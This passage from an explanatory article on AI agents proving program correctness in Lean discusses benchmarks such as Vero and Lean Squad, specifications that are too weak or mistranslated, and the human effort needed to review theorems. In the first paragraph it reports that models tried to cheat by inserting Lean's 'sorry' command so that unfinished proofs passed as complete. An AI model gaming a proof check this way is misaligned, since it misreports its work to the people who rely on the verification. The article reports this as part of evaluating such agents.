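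The researchers also inspected five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% mistranslated the original task. So in roughly a quarter of these solutions, the model had proved something other than what the task intended. The models were not at fault in these cases, but in others they tried to cheat, and the researchers had to block tricks such as inserting `sorry`, a Lean command that lets an unfinished proof pass as complete.

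Most of those tasks need fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole projects in Lean, based on real software such as blockchain protocols and distributed systems. The agents had to write 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%), and ten weren't completed by any agent. On the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications.

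This is much higher than the 27% for Lean a year earlier, but the two figures can't show a trend because the tasks are different and Vero's agents could use Lean's tools freely. In Vero, agents sometimes rewrote the program to make a difficult proof easier, and on large projects the rewrite broke proofs elsewhere, a problem that small tasks hide. They also tended to prove each specification separately instead of proving general results that many proofs could share.

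### Finding bad specifications

One of Vero's projects is a simple bank ledger. A specification requires that when the program creates an account that doesn't already exist, the new account's balance is zero. A program could meet this requirement while erasing every other account. It could also report that every possible account already exists, so the requirement never applies. Ye and colleagues deal with this by giving each function several specifications that limit one another.

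They also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program violates it. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The check works well against specifications that demand too much, but it can't catch a weak one such as the ordering requirement, which is too easy to satisfy.

Researchers could check whether a specification is too weak by replacing a correct function with a deliberately wrong one, such as a sorting function that returns an empty list, and asking agents to prove that it meets the specification. If an agent succeeds, the specification is too weak. Agents could easily try thousands of such replacements, but they would find only the kinds of gap that somebody thought to test for.

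Speed has to be specified separately. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible arrangement until it finds one in order would satisfy the repaired specification, but it could have to try about 2.4 quintillion arrangements to sort 20 different numbers. Vero's agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. That is sensible if speed doesn't matter, but the original programmers may have chosen the complicated algorithm because it was fast.

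### When agents write the specifications too

People wrote or reviewed the specifications in Vero, an average of 63 per project. That is far less to read than the code and proofs, but a large program could need thousands of specifications, so agents are starting to write them as well.

Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that study an existing program, decide what to specify, and prove it in Lean with almost no human work. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems, because agents can easily prove many theorems that are not useful. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents 11,533 machine-generated candidate specifications for 2,045 programs, produced to create tasks for training and testing agents. According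 to the paper, the method is useful only if the specifications capture the intended behaviour.

An agent that derives a specification from existing code may copy the code's mistakes. The faulty date parser described earlier never treats a century year as a leap year. An agent could read that code, write "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100", and prove that the parser follows this rule for every possible date. The kernel would accept the proof, and the parser would still reject 29/02/2000.

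De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read logic. An accurate explanation would help someone who knows the calendar spot the missing exception. He also points out that deciding what counts as correct isn't always a technical question. The specification of a voting system or a medical device involves choices about values, and a public specification at least lets people see and dispute them.

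Somebody still has to read the theorem statements. Reading Lean Squad's 1,200 would take 20 hours at a minute each. That is reasonable for software that flies a drone, but few teams that have stopped reading their code are likely to do it for an ordinary web application.
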